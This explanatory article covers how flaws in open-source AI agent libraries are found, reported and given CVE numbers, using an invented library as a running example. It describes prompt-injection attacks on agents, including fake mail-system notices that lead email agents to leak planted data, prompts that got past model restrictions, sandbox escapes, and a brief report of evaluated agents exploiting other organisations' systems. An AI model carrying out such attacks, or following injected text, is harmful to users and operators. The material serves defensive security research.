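# How flaws in open-source AI tools are found, reported and published

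## From a bug in an AI tool to a public record

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the program's owner meant to prevent, such as reading private files or running commands on another person's machine. Much of the software for building on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, is open source, which means anyone may read, copy and run the code for free. Outsiders find many of its vulnerabilities, and organisations that did not help write the software often publish the records of them. People who run the software rely on these records to learn that they need to upgrade.

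Open-source AI tools include libraries for building agents, programs in which a language model chooses and calls tools such as a command shell, files or a web service. Others are workflow builders, which let people connect such steps on a screen, and model servers, which load a model and answer requests to it over a network. *AgentLens* (2026), a work on auditing agents for security flaws, cites Langflow, a low-code tool for building AI applications; MetaGPT, a framework for teams of cooperating agents; and the programming assistants Goose and Cline.

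Agent libraries are risky to run because their behavior depends partly on text that a model generates, which in turn depends on the model's input. According to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), several agent systems pass model-written code straight to an interpreter, the program that executes it. An attacker can plant instructions in that code by putting hostile text in a prompt or in a document that the agent retrieves. Many operators run the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, but attackers can escape from a badly configured one.

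A successful attacker can also reach much of the user's computer. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) describes agents that act on the shell, filesystem, browser, messaging applications and stored credentials of the computer they run on. The credentials matter most to people elsewhere because they give access to other services. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) classified 470 advisories, or security notices, for OpenClaw, a single open-source agent of this type. The high count reflects close scrutiny as well as weaknesses in the code.

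### One flaw, from finder to upgrade

Suppose an invented agent library, Pelmet, gives the model a calculator. The model writes a line of Python code, Pelmet runs it, and the model receives the answer. The maintainers, two volunteers responsible for the project, intended the calculator for arithmetic, but nothing in Pelmet restricts the code to arithmetic. A travel company uses Pelmet to sort its customers' emails. A stranger could send an email that leads the model to write other code, and Pelmet would run it with access to the company's files and its keys for payment and mail services. This is called remote code execution, which means that an attacker runs their own commands on someone else's machine over a network.

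A student who is reading Pelmet's source code notices the missing restriction. She writes a proof of concept, meaning code or steps that show that a flaw is exploitable, tries it on her own computer and sends it privately to the maintainers. In the vocabulary of CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* she is both finder and reporter. (CERT/CC is a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has long mediated between finders and software makers.)

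Nobody pays the student, but other finders earn a salary from a university or a security company, or hope for a bug bounty, a reward for a valid report. The platform huntr paid bounties for flaws in open-source AI software until mid-2026. *Takedown* (2025), which covers attacks against coding agents, cites huntr reports on the libraries Vanna and LlamaIndex. In both libraries, hostile text could lead to code execution. The Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, buys flaws from finders, reports them to the maintainers and publishes its own advisories.

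Pelmet's maintainers now have to check that the report is right, decide how urgent it is, and write and test a fix. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, recommends in its *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* that projects prepare three things in advance: a channel for reports, a way to develop the fix in private, and a list of people who may be told of the flaw during the embargo, the period in which everyone involved keeps it secret. Many projects use GitHub Security Advisories, a feature of the code-hosting site that gives maintainers a private space to discuss a report and a public page to announce the flaw afterwards. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites one such page, for a remote code execution flaw in the part of the model server vLLM that reads a model's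 tool calls. Pelmet's two volunteers do all of this work in their evenings, and the travel company has never paid them.

The flaw also needs a name that everyone can use. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which dates from 1999, provides public CVE records, each of which identifies one software vulnerability by a unique number. The non-profit corporation MITRE maintains the programme, and the US government sponsors it through its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its funding has not always looked secure. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a contracting fiasco in 2025 and a later plan to write CISA's role into law through an amendment to the 2027 defence bill.

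Most CVE numbers come from a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign the numbers and publish the records. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) list software suppliers, open-source projects, researchers, national response teams, vulnerability databases and bounty providers among the organisations that act as CNAs. A third-party CNA publishes records about software it does not own. Pelmet's maintainers are not a CNA, so they request a number from GitHub, which is one.

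If the maintainers had ignored the student, she could still have obtained a number. MITRE, as CNA of last resort, accepts requests from finders when the supplier won't request a number or can't be reached. She could also have gone to VulDB, a commercial vulnerability database that, as a CNA, mainly covers products no other CNA covers. According to VulDB's *CNA Story*, the company began in 1997 and has customers who choose it mostly for speed.

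The finished CVE record is short. The CVE Program requires it to identify at least one affected product and the type or cause of the flaw, but only recommends identifying the corrected versions. The record then passes from the CVE list to advisory databases, which are collections of notices that scanners read. The best known is the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs at public expense. New records typically appear there within an hour, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*. Analysts may then add a severity score, a category of weakness and a machine-readable statement of which products the flaw affects.

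For a small library, that last step may never happen. Since 15 April 2026, NIST analysts have given priority to flaws with known attacks, flaws in software used within the federal government and flaws in software that meets an official definition of "critical" (NIST, 2026). The NVD still lists all other flaws, but NIST schedules no immediate work on them. GitHub keeps its own advisory database, arranged by package name, which can still bring a record to users without NIST's additions.

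The travel company runs a scanner, a program that compares the packages on its computers with the version numbers in such a database. When the scanner raises an alert about Pelmet, an engineer reads it, tests the corrected version and installs it, and the company pays for her time. The company is a downstream user, meaning anyone who runs the affected software or builds on it, directly or through another package. CERT/CC calls such a user a "deployer". If the database contains the wrong version numbers, the scanner gives no alert or a false one. If Pelmet had been part of a larger product, the engineer might have had to wait for that product's makers to upgrade first.

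CISA also keeps the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a much smaller list of flaws that attackers have used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* says a flaw must meet all three conditions to be listed: a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation, and a clear remedy, such as an update or removal of the product. An attempted attack on a honeypot, a decoy system left open to record attacks, counts as exploitation, but scanning the internet for vulnerable machines or publishing a proof of concept does not. Evidence of attacks has gained weight in US policy. In June 2026, CISA ordered federal agencies to patch by real-world risk instead of severity score, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*.

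### The dates, and how much of them is public

Pelmet's story contains six dates that recur in every dispute about disclosure.

| Date | What happens | Where a trace may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Someone first recognises the flaw | The finder's own account, if there is one |
| Report | The finder tells the maintainer | Private messages |
| Publication | Outsiders can first read enough to identify the flaw | An advisory, a CVE record, a blog post or a public bug report |
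| Release of a fix | Users can first install a corrected version | The project's release page |
| First attack | Someone first uses the flaw against a system without its owner's permission | Honeypot logs and incident reports |
| Upgrade | One particular installation begins to run the corrected version | The operator's own logs |

For real flaws, several of these dates are usually missing. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, collected machine-readable evidence on 3,758 vulnerabilities with signs of exploitation, in software of every kind. They found a publication date for 98.1% of them, a fix date for 15.7%, and a report date for none. They also found 362 discovery dates, but nearly all came from Red Hat and gave the day that company learned of the flaw.

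Dates of first attack need particular care. In the same collection, 2,401 of the 3,756 dates were the day a catalogue listed the flaw, so the attack itself must have come earlier. CISA, for example, listed 287 vulnerabilities on 3 November 2021 because its catalogue opened that day. At best, a recorded date is that of the first attack anyone noticed.

Some of these events have to happen in a set order. As CERT/CC points out, a maintainer has to know of a flaw before a fix can be ready, and a fix has to be ready before anyone can install it. The other events can happen at almost any point. CERT/CC's *Sequences of Events and Possible Histories in CVD* builds a formal model from six events of this sort and counts 720 conceivable orders before applying any such limits.

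A fix can come before or after the public record. Hasan, Pan and colleagues (2026) traced 593 vulnerabilities in Java packages in *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation*. For 487 of them, a fixed version was released before the NVD record appeared. For another 66, the fix was already in the project's code by then, but users had no release to install, and the remaining 40 had no fix. These packages are not AI tools, and measuring against the NVD date can make the projects' response look better than it was. In 216 of the 487 cases, a public bug report or proposed code change came before the fix, so an attentive attacker could have read about the flaw well before the NVD listed it.

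### Who decides the order

The CVE Program does not impose a disclosure policy on its members, so what happens to a flaw depends largely on what its finder and maintainer choose to do.

In coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer about the flaw privately, and it is made public only when a fix is ready or an agreed deadline passes. Ideally, the advisory and the corrected version come out together. If the maintainer is slow or silent and the deadline passes, the result is a zero-day advisory, a public notice of a flaw that has no fix yet. *On the Threat of npm Vulnerable Dependencies in Node.js Applications* (2020) describes such a deadline at npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, whose security team published advisories after 45 days even without a fix, sometimes with a proof of concept.

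A finder may also publish at once, which security researchers call full disclosure. *PACE* (2013) describes a suspected flaw in Microsoft Windows that became public on Twitter and a mailing list. Other people confirmed it, a working exploit appeared, followed by better ones, and the vulnerability databases recorded the flaw after some delay. The usual objection, which *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports, is that attackers learn of the weakness before anyone can fix it. However, downstream users who know of a flaw can at least switch off the affected part, and secrecy doesn't protect them from an attacker who may already have found it.

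In a silent fix, the maintainer corrects the code without mentioning that the change concerns security. Hasan and colleagues classed 361 of 832 fixes as silent. A silent fix can be an ordinary stage of coordinated disclosure, since guidelines advise maintainers not to mention the vulnerability in the fix itself, and an advisory follows later. Sometimes, though, no advisory or CVE record follows. Either way, the corrected code of an open-source project is public, and a skilled reader can work out the flaw from the change.

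For a downstream user, the important measure is the window of exposure, which is the time when an installation is vulnerable and an attacker could know how to attack it. The table below follows Pelmet's flaw along each course, in days after the student discovered it. All the numbers are invented. Installation A takes every new release on the day it comes out, and installation B takes it 90 days later.

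| Course | Report | Publication | Fix released | First attack | Window for A | Window for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated, fix in time | 3 | 40 | 40 | 55 | none | 90 days |
| Publication at a 90-day deadline | 3 | 93 | 110 | 98 | 17 days | 107 days |
| Immediate publication | 1 | 1 | 15 | 4 | 14 days | 104 days |
| Silent fix, advisory later | 3 | 100 | 40 | 70 | none | 60 to 90 days |

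The figure for the silent fix is a range because the starting point is uncertain. An attacker could have read the changed code from day 40, and somebody had evidently worked out the flaw by day 70, a month before the advisory. Installation B's scanner reported nothing during that time.

The other windows start at publication, assuming nobody hostile found the flaw sooner. If a criminal had noticed Pelmet's calculator on the same day as the student, both installations would have been exposed from that day on every course, and the 93 days of secrecy in the second row would have been the most dangerous. If someone sets up a third installation from an old copy of Pelmet a year later, its window opens on its first day, long after the fix.

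## How researchers find flaws in agent libraries: audits and controlled tests

The student in the previous section found Pelmet's flaw by reading the source code. A large agent library can have more than a thousand source files, so researchers who want to check many libraries use software for part of the reading. Their methods differ, but most of them search for a route by which text from an outsider reaches an operation that can do harm.

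### From a tool setting to a command

Suppose Pelmet also has a tool that converts documents to PDF. The model chooses the name of the finished file based on the user's request. Pelmet inserts that name into the command that starts the converter, then passes the command to the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. This works as intended with a name such as "report". But a shell treats certain punctuation marks as the end of one command and the start of another. If the name contains such a mark followed by the command that displays today's date, the shell converts the document and then displays the date. It would also run a harmful command placed there, such as one that copies the company's customer list.

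Auditors describe this flaw as a path from a source, the user's request, where outside text enters, to a sink, the shell call, where that text can do harm. The model copies the text into the setting and Pelmet's code builds the shell command, but neither step removes the punctuation. Researchers call the search for such paths taint analysis, because it treats outside text as tainted until a check has cleaned it. Pelmet's maintainers could add a check that allows only letters and digits in file names. A better fix would be for Pelmet to start the converter directly and pass the file name as a separate argument, so that no shell interprets it.

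Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, describe a real flaw of this kind in a popular open-source agent, whose developers have since fixed it. A user's message arrived through the agent's web service, and the model chose a document-search tool and copied part of the message into the tool's input. The tool checked only that the input contained a certain keyword, then passed the rest to a Python function that runs text as code. The agent used the model's answer to pick the tool at run time, so the line of code that started the tool did not name it. Such indirect calls are common in Python, the language of most agent libraries, and they make automatic tracing much harder.

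### Flaws that keep recurring

Pelmet's file converter has a command injection flaw, which lets outside text become part of a command. Its calculator evaluated untrusted code, which means it ran outside text as a program. Path traversal would let a stranger read or overwrite files elsewhere on the disk if Pelmet kept its files in one folder but accepted file names that contain steps up to a parent folder. Unsafe deserialisation means loading a stranger's saved data in a format that can carry instructions, which run as soon as a program loads the file. A server without authentication carries out requests from the network without checking who sent them.

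Web developers have known about all five flaws for decades, but agent software creates new ways for them to occur. Many agent libraries are designed to run model-written code, as Pelmet's calculator does. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) describes libraries that answer questions about a table of figures in this way. Developers can't predict what code the model will write. Filtering the user's wording catches little, because countless different sentences can lead a model to write the same code.

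Developers also tend to leave security to the model. In Microsoft's TaskWeaver agent, for example, developers wrote an instruction for the model to reject risky requests, where a conventional program would check for them in its code. Such instructions stop some attacks, but Liu and colleagues exploited all 34 of the flaws they tried in agents of this kind. They had to use prompts to get past the model's restrictions in 14 cases and escape from a sandbox in five.

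Deserialisation flaws arise because people download models, and small add-on files called adapters, from strangers. In LLaMA-Factory, a tool for training models, a user could supply the location of an adapter, and the software would load the file without a safety check and run any code in it. In *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this flaw with others in a collection of 251 public vulnerabilities from 18 AI projects. They found nine deserialisation flaws in the model-loading code of five projects. They also found 13 access-control bypasses, the group closest to missing authentication, in four projects. Another 11 flaws, in seven projects, let an outsider choose a web address for the server to fetch, which can expose machines on a private network. The largest group was 16 flaws in model servers that let a request use up the server's resources.

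These counts depend on what people searched for. Most audits start with a list of dangerous functions, so they miss flaws that involve none of them. Path traversal hardly appears in the academic results. The closest case is one flaw that allows reading and writing arbitrary files, among the 20 that Liu and colleagues found. Taint analysis is poorly suited to finding missing authentication because the flaw is a missing check.

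### Reading the code without running it

Static analysis examines source code without executing it. LLMSmith, which Liu and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2024, was an early static analysis tool for AI libraries. It starts at the sink, for example a function that executes code, and searches the library for files that mention the function's name. It then builds a call chain by finding the functions in those files that call the sink, then the callers of those functions, and so on until it reaches a function that application developers use directly. LLMSmith does not check whether a user's text travels along the chain, so the researchers checked this by hand.

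The shortcut let the tool extract 51 chains from 11 libraries in about 20 seconds. A general-purpose analyser had produced nothing for LangChain, a widely used agent library, after more than 24 hours. The researchers could use 44 of the 51 chains to run arbitrary code, so the false-positive rate was 13.7%.

LLMSmith did much worse in a later test by Liu and colleagues, who built the rival tool AgentFuzz. Run on 20 complete agent applications, it reported 10 real flaws and 332 false ones, or about 34 reports for every real flaw. The researchers traced the false reports to three causes: users had no control over the text that reached the sink, LLMSmith mismatched functions with similar names, or it failed to detect checks the developers had added. It also missed 25 of the 35 flaws known to the researchers. In 16 of those cases the dangerous function was not on its list, and in the other nine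 an indirect call broke the chain. The comparison comes from a competitor and uses different targets, but the causes are plausible, and the original paper had already named two of them. A maintainer could check the reports in an afternoon at the earlier rate, but would need several weeks at this one.

In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) used static analysis to trace tainted data in 75 open-source repositories. Developers confirmed seven flaws and fixed five.

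### Running the software with hostile input

Fuzzing means running a program on a great many inputs and keeping the ones that come closest to causing trouble. A traditional fuzzer changes its inputs a few bits at a time, which achieves little against an agent that expects a sentence. AgentFuzz therefore writes sentences, in these steps:

1. Static analysis lists the sinks in an agent and the functions that lead to them.
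2. A language model reads the names of those functions and writes a request that should make the agent use the right tool.
3. AgentFuzz runs the agent and scores the request by how near the program came to the sink and how well the request matched the tool's purpose.
4. It rewrites the best requests. If the agent chose the wrong tool, it changes the wording. If a check in the code stopped the text, it works out what the check requires, such as a keyword, and puts that into the request.
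5. When a request reaches the sink, AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test, such as code that prints the number 1, and records whether it arrives.

Against Pelmet's converter, the testing tool would start with a request for an ordinary PDF and work up to a request for one with a very unusual file name. Every report includes a request that triggered the flaw, which explains why Liu and colleagues found no false positives among their 34 reports. They found flaws in 14 of 20 agents, using about three and a half hours of processor time per agent.

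Two studies from 2026 extend the idea. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* presents AgentDoS, a tool that writes requests that drive an agent to use up its resources. AgentDoS found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 agents. *ChainFuzzer*, by Wu, Nan and colleagues, looks for flaws that arise when an agent uses several tools in succession. In their example, a user asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web for a patch, downloads it, saves it as a file and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let whoever wrote the web page with the patch run code on the user's machine.

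ChainFuzzer works out from the tools' code which tools can pass data to one another. It then revises its request until the agent follows a given chain of tools five times in a row, and only then adds hostile content. It reported 365 flaws in 19 of 20 agents, 302 of which required more than one tool. In 140 cases the hostile content came from outside sources such as web pages instead of from the user's message, so these flaws can affect operators even if they trust their own users.

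The count of 365 is more than ten times AgentFuzz's, although 13 of the 20 agents appear in both samples. Testing combinations of tools accounts for much of the gap, but the definition of a flaw also contributes. For command injection, Wu and colleagues counted a success whenever text an attacker could influence reached a function that runs commands. An agent built to download and run scripts meets that condition by design, so its maintainers might reject the report.

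### Looking for the same mistake elsewhere

A published flaw can also help researchers find unpublished ones. Developers of AI tools often solve the same problems independently, and Dong and colleagues found that they often make the same mistakes. The researchers call such a repeated flaw a variant. Programs that search for copied code can miss variants because the code may look quite different. For example, LLaMA-Factory's adapter flaw has a variant in ms-swift, another training tool. In LLaMA-Factory, one function passes the adapter's location to the next until the file loads. In ms-swift, a web page builds a command that starts a separate program, which then loads the file. An analyser that follows only function calls can't trace the location past that command.

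Their tool, INFRASCOPE, divides the search among three language-model agents. The first describes the known flaw in general terms (where the text enters, what route it takes and which check is missing) and sorts the target's code by the job each part does. The second reads the code, starting with the parts that do the same job as the flawed one, and keeps notes on the files it has read and the ideas it has rejected. The third checks each suspected flaw against the code and, where it safely can, builds a proof of concept and runs it in an isolated container.

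Starting from eight known flaws, INFRASCOPE searched 20 repositories and made 31 reports, of which 24 were right and seven wrong. Claude Code, a general coding agent, started from the same eight and found 25 flaws, but it also made 39 wrong reports and processed seven times as much text. Most of INFRASCOPE's wrong reports misjudged what the software was meant to do. In one, it correctly showed that a notebook feature ran any code the user typed, but notebooks are meant to run the user's code. Executing a proof of concept cannot settle such cases, because that requires knowing what the maintainers meant to allow.

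The same method works within one project. INFRASCOPE started from a single OpenClaw advisory, about a way for a command to bypass the list of approved commands, and found three related flaws. It found one of them only after the researchers had corrected its map of the code. Attackers can also use an advisory about one tool to work out where to look for flaws in its competitors. Dong and colleagues argue that maintainers of similar projects should check their own code as soon as a flaw becomes public.

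The table lists the audits that give a count of CVE numbers.

| Audit | Targets | Method | Flaws reported | CVE numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMSmith, Liu and colleagues | 11 libraries | Call chains, checked by hand | 20 | 13 |
| AgentFuzz, Liu and colleagues | 20 agents | Fuzzing | 34 | 23 or 27 |
| AgentDoS, *Autonomy Comes with Costs* | 20 agents | Fuzzing for resource exhaustion | 36 | 15 |
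| INFRASCOPE, Dong and colleagues | 20 repositories and OpenClaw | Variant search by agents | More than 20 | 4 |

The AgentFuzz paper gives two CVE counts, 23 in its abstract and 27 in its account of disclosure. All the CVE counts are snapshots that depend as much on how quickly others responded as on the quality of the findings. When the papers appeared, developers had confirmed 17 of the 20 flaws LLMSmith found and acknowledged 11 of those INFRASCOPE found.

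### Estimating what the tests missed

Researchers can check every report a tool makes, but they have no list of the flaws it failed to report. Instead, they usually pool the findings of several tools and calculate what share each one found. INFRASCOPE missed 45 of the 69 flaws in such a pool. It probably missed a larger share of all the flaws, since the pool leaves out any that every tool overlooked. The number missed also depends on how many rounds of reading a tool does. INFRASCOPE stopped after three rounds per repository. When the researchers allowed more rounds on one project, it reported flaws it had missed, after the eighth round and at roughly three times the cost.

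Liu and colleagues checked this more directly. From the 828 dangerous calls in their 20 agents, they randomly sampled 83 that AgentFuzz had not flagged and reviewed them by hand. In 78 cases users had no control over the text, and in four a strict check protected the call. The remaining case was a real flaw, in which the agent stored hostile text from one message and used it only when the next message arrived. At that rate, the roughly 790 calls that AgentFuzz did not flag would contain about ten undetected flaws. Because the sample was small and contained only one flaw, the true number could be as low as one or as high as about fifty.

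The choice of targets also limits the results. AgentFuzz's sample included only projects with at least 1,000 stars on GitHub, a rough sign of popularity, and ChainFuzzer's included only those with at least 2,000. A small library like Pelmet would have been in neither. AgentFuzz found nothing in six of its agents, which means that five minutes of testing per dangerous call produced no working attack of the types on its list. An operator can't conclude that these agents are safe, or that an agent with seven reported flaws has no others.

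### Flaws without fixes: the email agents

Researchers can also test an application without its source code. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) tested 63 applications this way, all of which use an agent to read and manage a user's email. Their attack is an email that imitates a notice from the mail system, for example about full storage, and presents the attacker's request as the fix. They used their own accounts, filled with invented private messages, and checked whether the agent revealed planted information. The attack worked on all 63 applications, after fewer than two attempts on average.

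They then contacted the makers of all 63 applications and of four agent libraries with email tools. All four library makers acknowledged the risk, but only 18 of the 63 application makers did. The reports led to 16 CVE numbers, but a CVE number doesn't mean a fix exists, and those flaws were still unfixed when the paper appeared.

Wu and colleagues published the general technique but withheld the CVE numbers, the names of the affected vendors and the complete attack messages. This makes it harder to attack a particular product. However, users of email agents can learn from the paper that such attacks work, but not whether their own application has an acknowledged flaw. With that information, some of them could have reduced the risk by withdrawing the agent's permission to send or delete messages.

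The flaw can be fixed, but the fix takes more than changing a line of code. The researchers built a prototype that checks with the mail provider whether the mailbox is full, then checks whether the proposed action makes sense for the user's task. It blocked the attack in all 480 trials. Only instructing the model to distrust such claims still let about 61% of attacks through.

### How much agents now do alone

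Researchers designed the procedure that INFRASCOPE's agents followed and picked the known flaws they worked with. Other systems need less help. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review from November led by researchers at NIST, rates the published evidence on software of every kind. Its scale of autonomy has six levels, from a system that contributes nothing to one that chooses its own targets. At the second-highest level, an agent completes the task on a given target with no human intervention, although people may check the results afterwards. The review separately rates correctness, which is the share of delivered results that hold up. A system is rated "expert" if its results hold up as often as a human expert's, or about nine times in ten where nobody has measured the experts. The reviewers chose this measure because the flaws a system misses in real software are unknown, so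 a high rating doesn't show that the search was thorough.

In early 2024, language models mostly carried out single steps that people had specified. By mid-2025, agents could find and validate flaws in a given target on their own. Bounty programmes judged 72% of 886 closed reports from one such agent, XBOW, to be genuine. In August 2025, a system for Android apps reached expert-level accuracy, with 97% of its reported flaws confirmed. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, reached that level on code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Independent firms confirmed 90.6% of its 1,752 assessed findings. Two months later, agents under evaluation at OpenAI chose their own targets, and found and exploited unknown flaws in other organisations' systems.

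Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider's supervision, followed within months. Lbath and colleagues measure how long the first open-weight system took to reach each level after the first system of any kind. For unsupervised discovery and validation, the delay was about 10 months at the standard where most results hold up and about 14 months at expert correctness. The 14-month figure depends heavily on a study of one company's code, in which 94.5% of an open-weight model's reports proved true.

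Both delays are upper bounds because they end at the first documented use on real software, and a model may have had the ability earlier. On twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models trailed closed ones by about eight months. In one test of attacks on browser engines, the open-weight GLM 5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. GLM 5.3 came out only four months after partners gained access to Mythos Preview.

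AI tools are already among the targets. INFRASCOPE ran on an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2, so a student like Pelmet's no longer needs a laboratory's permission, or much experience, to search a library this way. First-time finders received most of the finder credits in CVE records in 2026, which Lbath and colleagues take as a sign that discovery has opened to people without a track record.

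## What the CVE rules and VulDB's policies require

A finder who has confirmed a flaw in a library like Pelmet can ask several organisations for a CVE number. All of them must follow the CVE Program's operational rules, whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026, and each also has its own policies. The rules cover the number and the record in detail but leave the timing of publication largely to the organisation that publishes.

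In these rules, "must" marks a duty, "should" a recommendation and "may" a free choice. Most of the protections for maintainers are recommendations. A CNA that seriously or repeatedly breaks the rules faces a review by its Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, and can lose its CNA status.

### Who has first claim on a number

Every CNA publishes a scope, a description of the vulnerabilities it covers. The CVE Program's rules require that the CNA with the most appropriate scope have the first opportunity to assign a number, which the programme calls a right of first refusal. That CNA is often the company or project that makes the software.

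Pelmet's two volunteers have no such right, so VulDB could assign a CVE number to a flaw in Pelmet without first offering them the choice. They could apply to become a CNA, but they would then have to answer requests promptly, keep their contact details current and publish records to the programme's standard.

The August revision limits the right of first refusal. A CNA loses the right if it requires anyone requesting a number to accept terms that restrict publication, such as a bounty programme's secrecy clause. If a CNA agrees that an unpublished flaw is real but declines to assign a number, another CNA with a suitable scope may now assign one without opening a dispute. A dispute is still necessary if the two disagree about whether the flaw exists.

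The rules also prevent a CNA from deciding a request solely on the ground that the product uses AI.

### What the maintainer can expect

A CNA that did not make the software should make a reasonable, good-faith effort to notify the maintainer before assigning a number. The rules set no waiting period and don't require a reply from the maintainer. Because a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE, handles so many requests, it may skip the notice if the maintainer is not a CNA. MITRE leaves all coordination to the finder and the maintainer.

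Each CNA must publish a disclosure policy, but the CVE Program doesn't prescribe its content. The rules list embargoes and agreed publication dates only as common elements of such a policy. The program also recommends assigning CVE numbers whether or not a fix exists. A zero-day advisory with a CVE number can therefore comply with the rules even if the maintainers first learn of the flaw from it.

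Another public page about a flaw must appear before its CVE record or at the same time. The CNA may write that page itself, so a VulDB entry and its CVE record can appear together as the first public notice of a flaw. MITRE is stricter and publishes a record only once the flaw is already public.

### The 72-hour rule

VulDB cites a deadline as one reason for working fast. According to VulDB's *Coordinated Disclosure*, last updated in March 2026, rule 4.2.1.2.3 expects a CNA to assign and publish a CVE within 72 hours when a flaw is already public. The rule is narrower than that. It applies to a public flaw for which some CNA has first claim, and it works in three steps:

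1. The CNA with first claim has 72 hours to respond to a request.
2. If it declines or does not respond, a Root must decide whether the flaw is real.
3. If the Root decides that it is, the Root must direct a CNA of last resort or another suitable CNA to assign a number, no later than 72 hours after learning of the refusal.

Neither period starts when the flaw becomes public, and neither requires VulDB to publish anything on its own initiative. Red Hat, the Root for some CNAs, applies the rule this way, so its CNA of last resort should assign a number within 72 hours of an instruction from the Root. The CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.1.0*, in force when VulDB updated its page, had the same wording, so a rule change does not explain VulDB's reading either.

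VulDB's reading has some basis for small projects. If no other CNA covers Pelmet, VulDB may be the CNA with the best claim. It would then have 72 hours to respond to a request about a public flaw before a Root took over the decision, but it wouldn't have to publish the record in that time.

A separate rule requires a CNA to publish a CVE record within 72 hours of making public the number it assigned. VulDB controls when that period starts, so the limit does not pressure it to cut short its contact with a maintainer.

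### When a default setting counts as a flaw

Missing authentication, a recurring flaw in AI tools, often results from a tool's settings. For example, a model server may accept requests from anyone on the network until its operator sets a password. Until August 2026, the CVE rules covered such cases in one sentence, which recommended treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities.

The CVE Program has kept that recommendation and added guidance on how to apply it. A CNA must make a reasonable effort to understand the default, and should consider the product's documentation and common uses. It should count a default as a vulnerability if an attacker could exploit it directly, or if it leads to surprising or poorly documented behaviour. It may exempt a default that is widely known and consistently well documented. It should not count well-documented changes that an authorised user makes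 to the defaults.

If Pelmet's server started without a password by default and every page of the manual warned about it, two careful CNAs could disagree about whether to assign a CVE number. An attacker could exploit the default directly, which is a reason to assign one, but the warnings might justify an exemption. According to the rules, such cases are more prone to disputes. If Pelmet set a password by default and the travel company's engineer removed it, there would normally be no CVE record.

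In one case, VulDB issued CVE-2025-15603 for Open WebUI, an open-source interface that people use to chat with language models on their own servers. The record concerned a default secret key, written into the code, for signing login tokens. The maintainers' explanation in Rapid7's *CVE-2025-15603* shows that every supported way of starting Open WebUI set or generated another key first, so only an unsupported way could reach the default. The line of code looks dangerous in isolation, and a reviewer has to follow the start-up scripts to see that supported start-ups don't use that key. VulDB withdrew the record as a false positive on 18 June 2026, according to Open WebUI's *Vulners*.

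### A submission to VulDB, step by step

If Pelmet's student went to VulDB, her submission would pass through roughly these steps, according to VulDB's *Submission Policy* of May 2026 and the pages on its work as a CNA:

1. She fills in a form with the names of the vendor and product, the affected versions and the type of flaw. VulDB welcomes exploit code, screenshots and videos but does not require them.
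2. The submission waits in a confidential queue. VulDB usually begins processing within 2 to 12 hours and makes a decision within 2 to 7 business days, or later if it has to consult someone else.
3. A moderator checks whether the flaw is new and credible. VulDB merges duplicates into existing entries, splits submissions that cover several flaws, and rejects spam and false reports. If the moderator can't verify the flaw, VulDB postpones or rejects the submission until someone supplies better details.
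4. VulDB checks whether another CNA covers the product. If one does, VulDB asks it to accept, reject or dispute the report, and hands over the case if it accepts.
5. If the maintainer may not know of the flaw, VulDB looks for an email address, preferably one meant for security reports, and sends a notice. It gives up if the only options are a web form, an issue tracker, a chat system or a telephone number.
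6. VulDB assigns a CVE number, tells the student and publishes both the entry and her submission. The details can take several hours to appear in the CVE list and the NVD.

The timetable describes ordinary processing and is not a guarantee. In October 2025, VulDB had more than 200,000 submissions waiting and expected to process about 6,000 CVEs that year. At that pace, the queue would take decades to clear. Paying enterprise customers have a priority queue, which VulDB promises in its *Service Level Agreement* to handle within four business hours. The wait for everyone else probably varies widely.

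The fourth step does not quite match the CVE rules. According to VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority*, VulDB continues with the case on its own if the responsible CNA rejects or disputes the report. Under the rules, a disagreement about whether a flaw exists must go through the dispute procedure if the flaw is unpublished. If the flaw is public, a Root decides. The submission policy is closer to the rules because it warns that VulDB might have to negotiate with MITRE, its Root.

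Between March and May 2026, VulDB also changed its *Submission Policy* from promising to notify maintainers only "under certain circumstances" to promising to do so "whenever possible".

### Who is supposed to talk to the maintainer

VulDB expects the submitter to contact the maintainer early and arrange coordinated disclosure. It will give the maintainer the submitter's contact details, but it does not offer to manage the conversation. It requires the submitter to make a reasonable effort to help.

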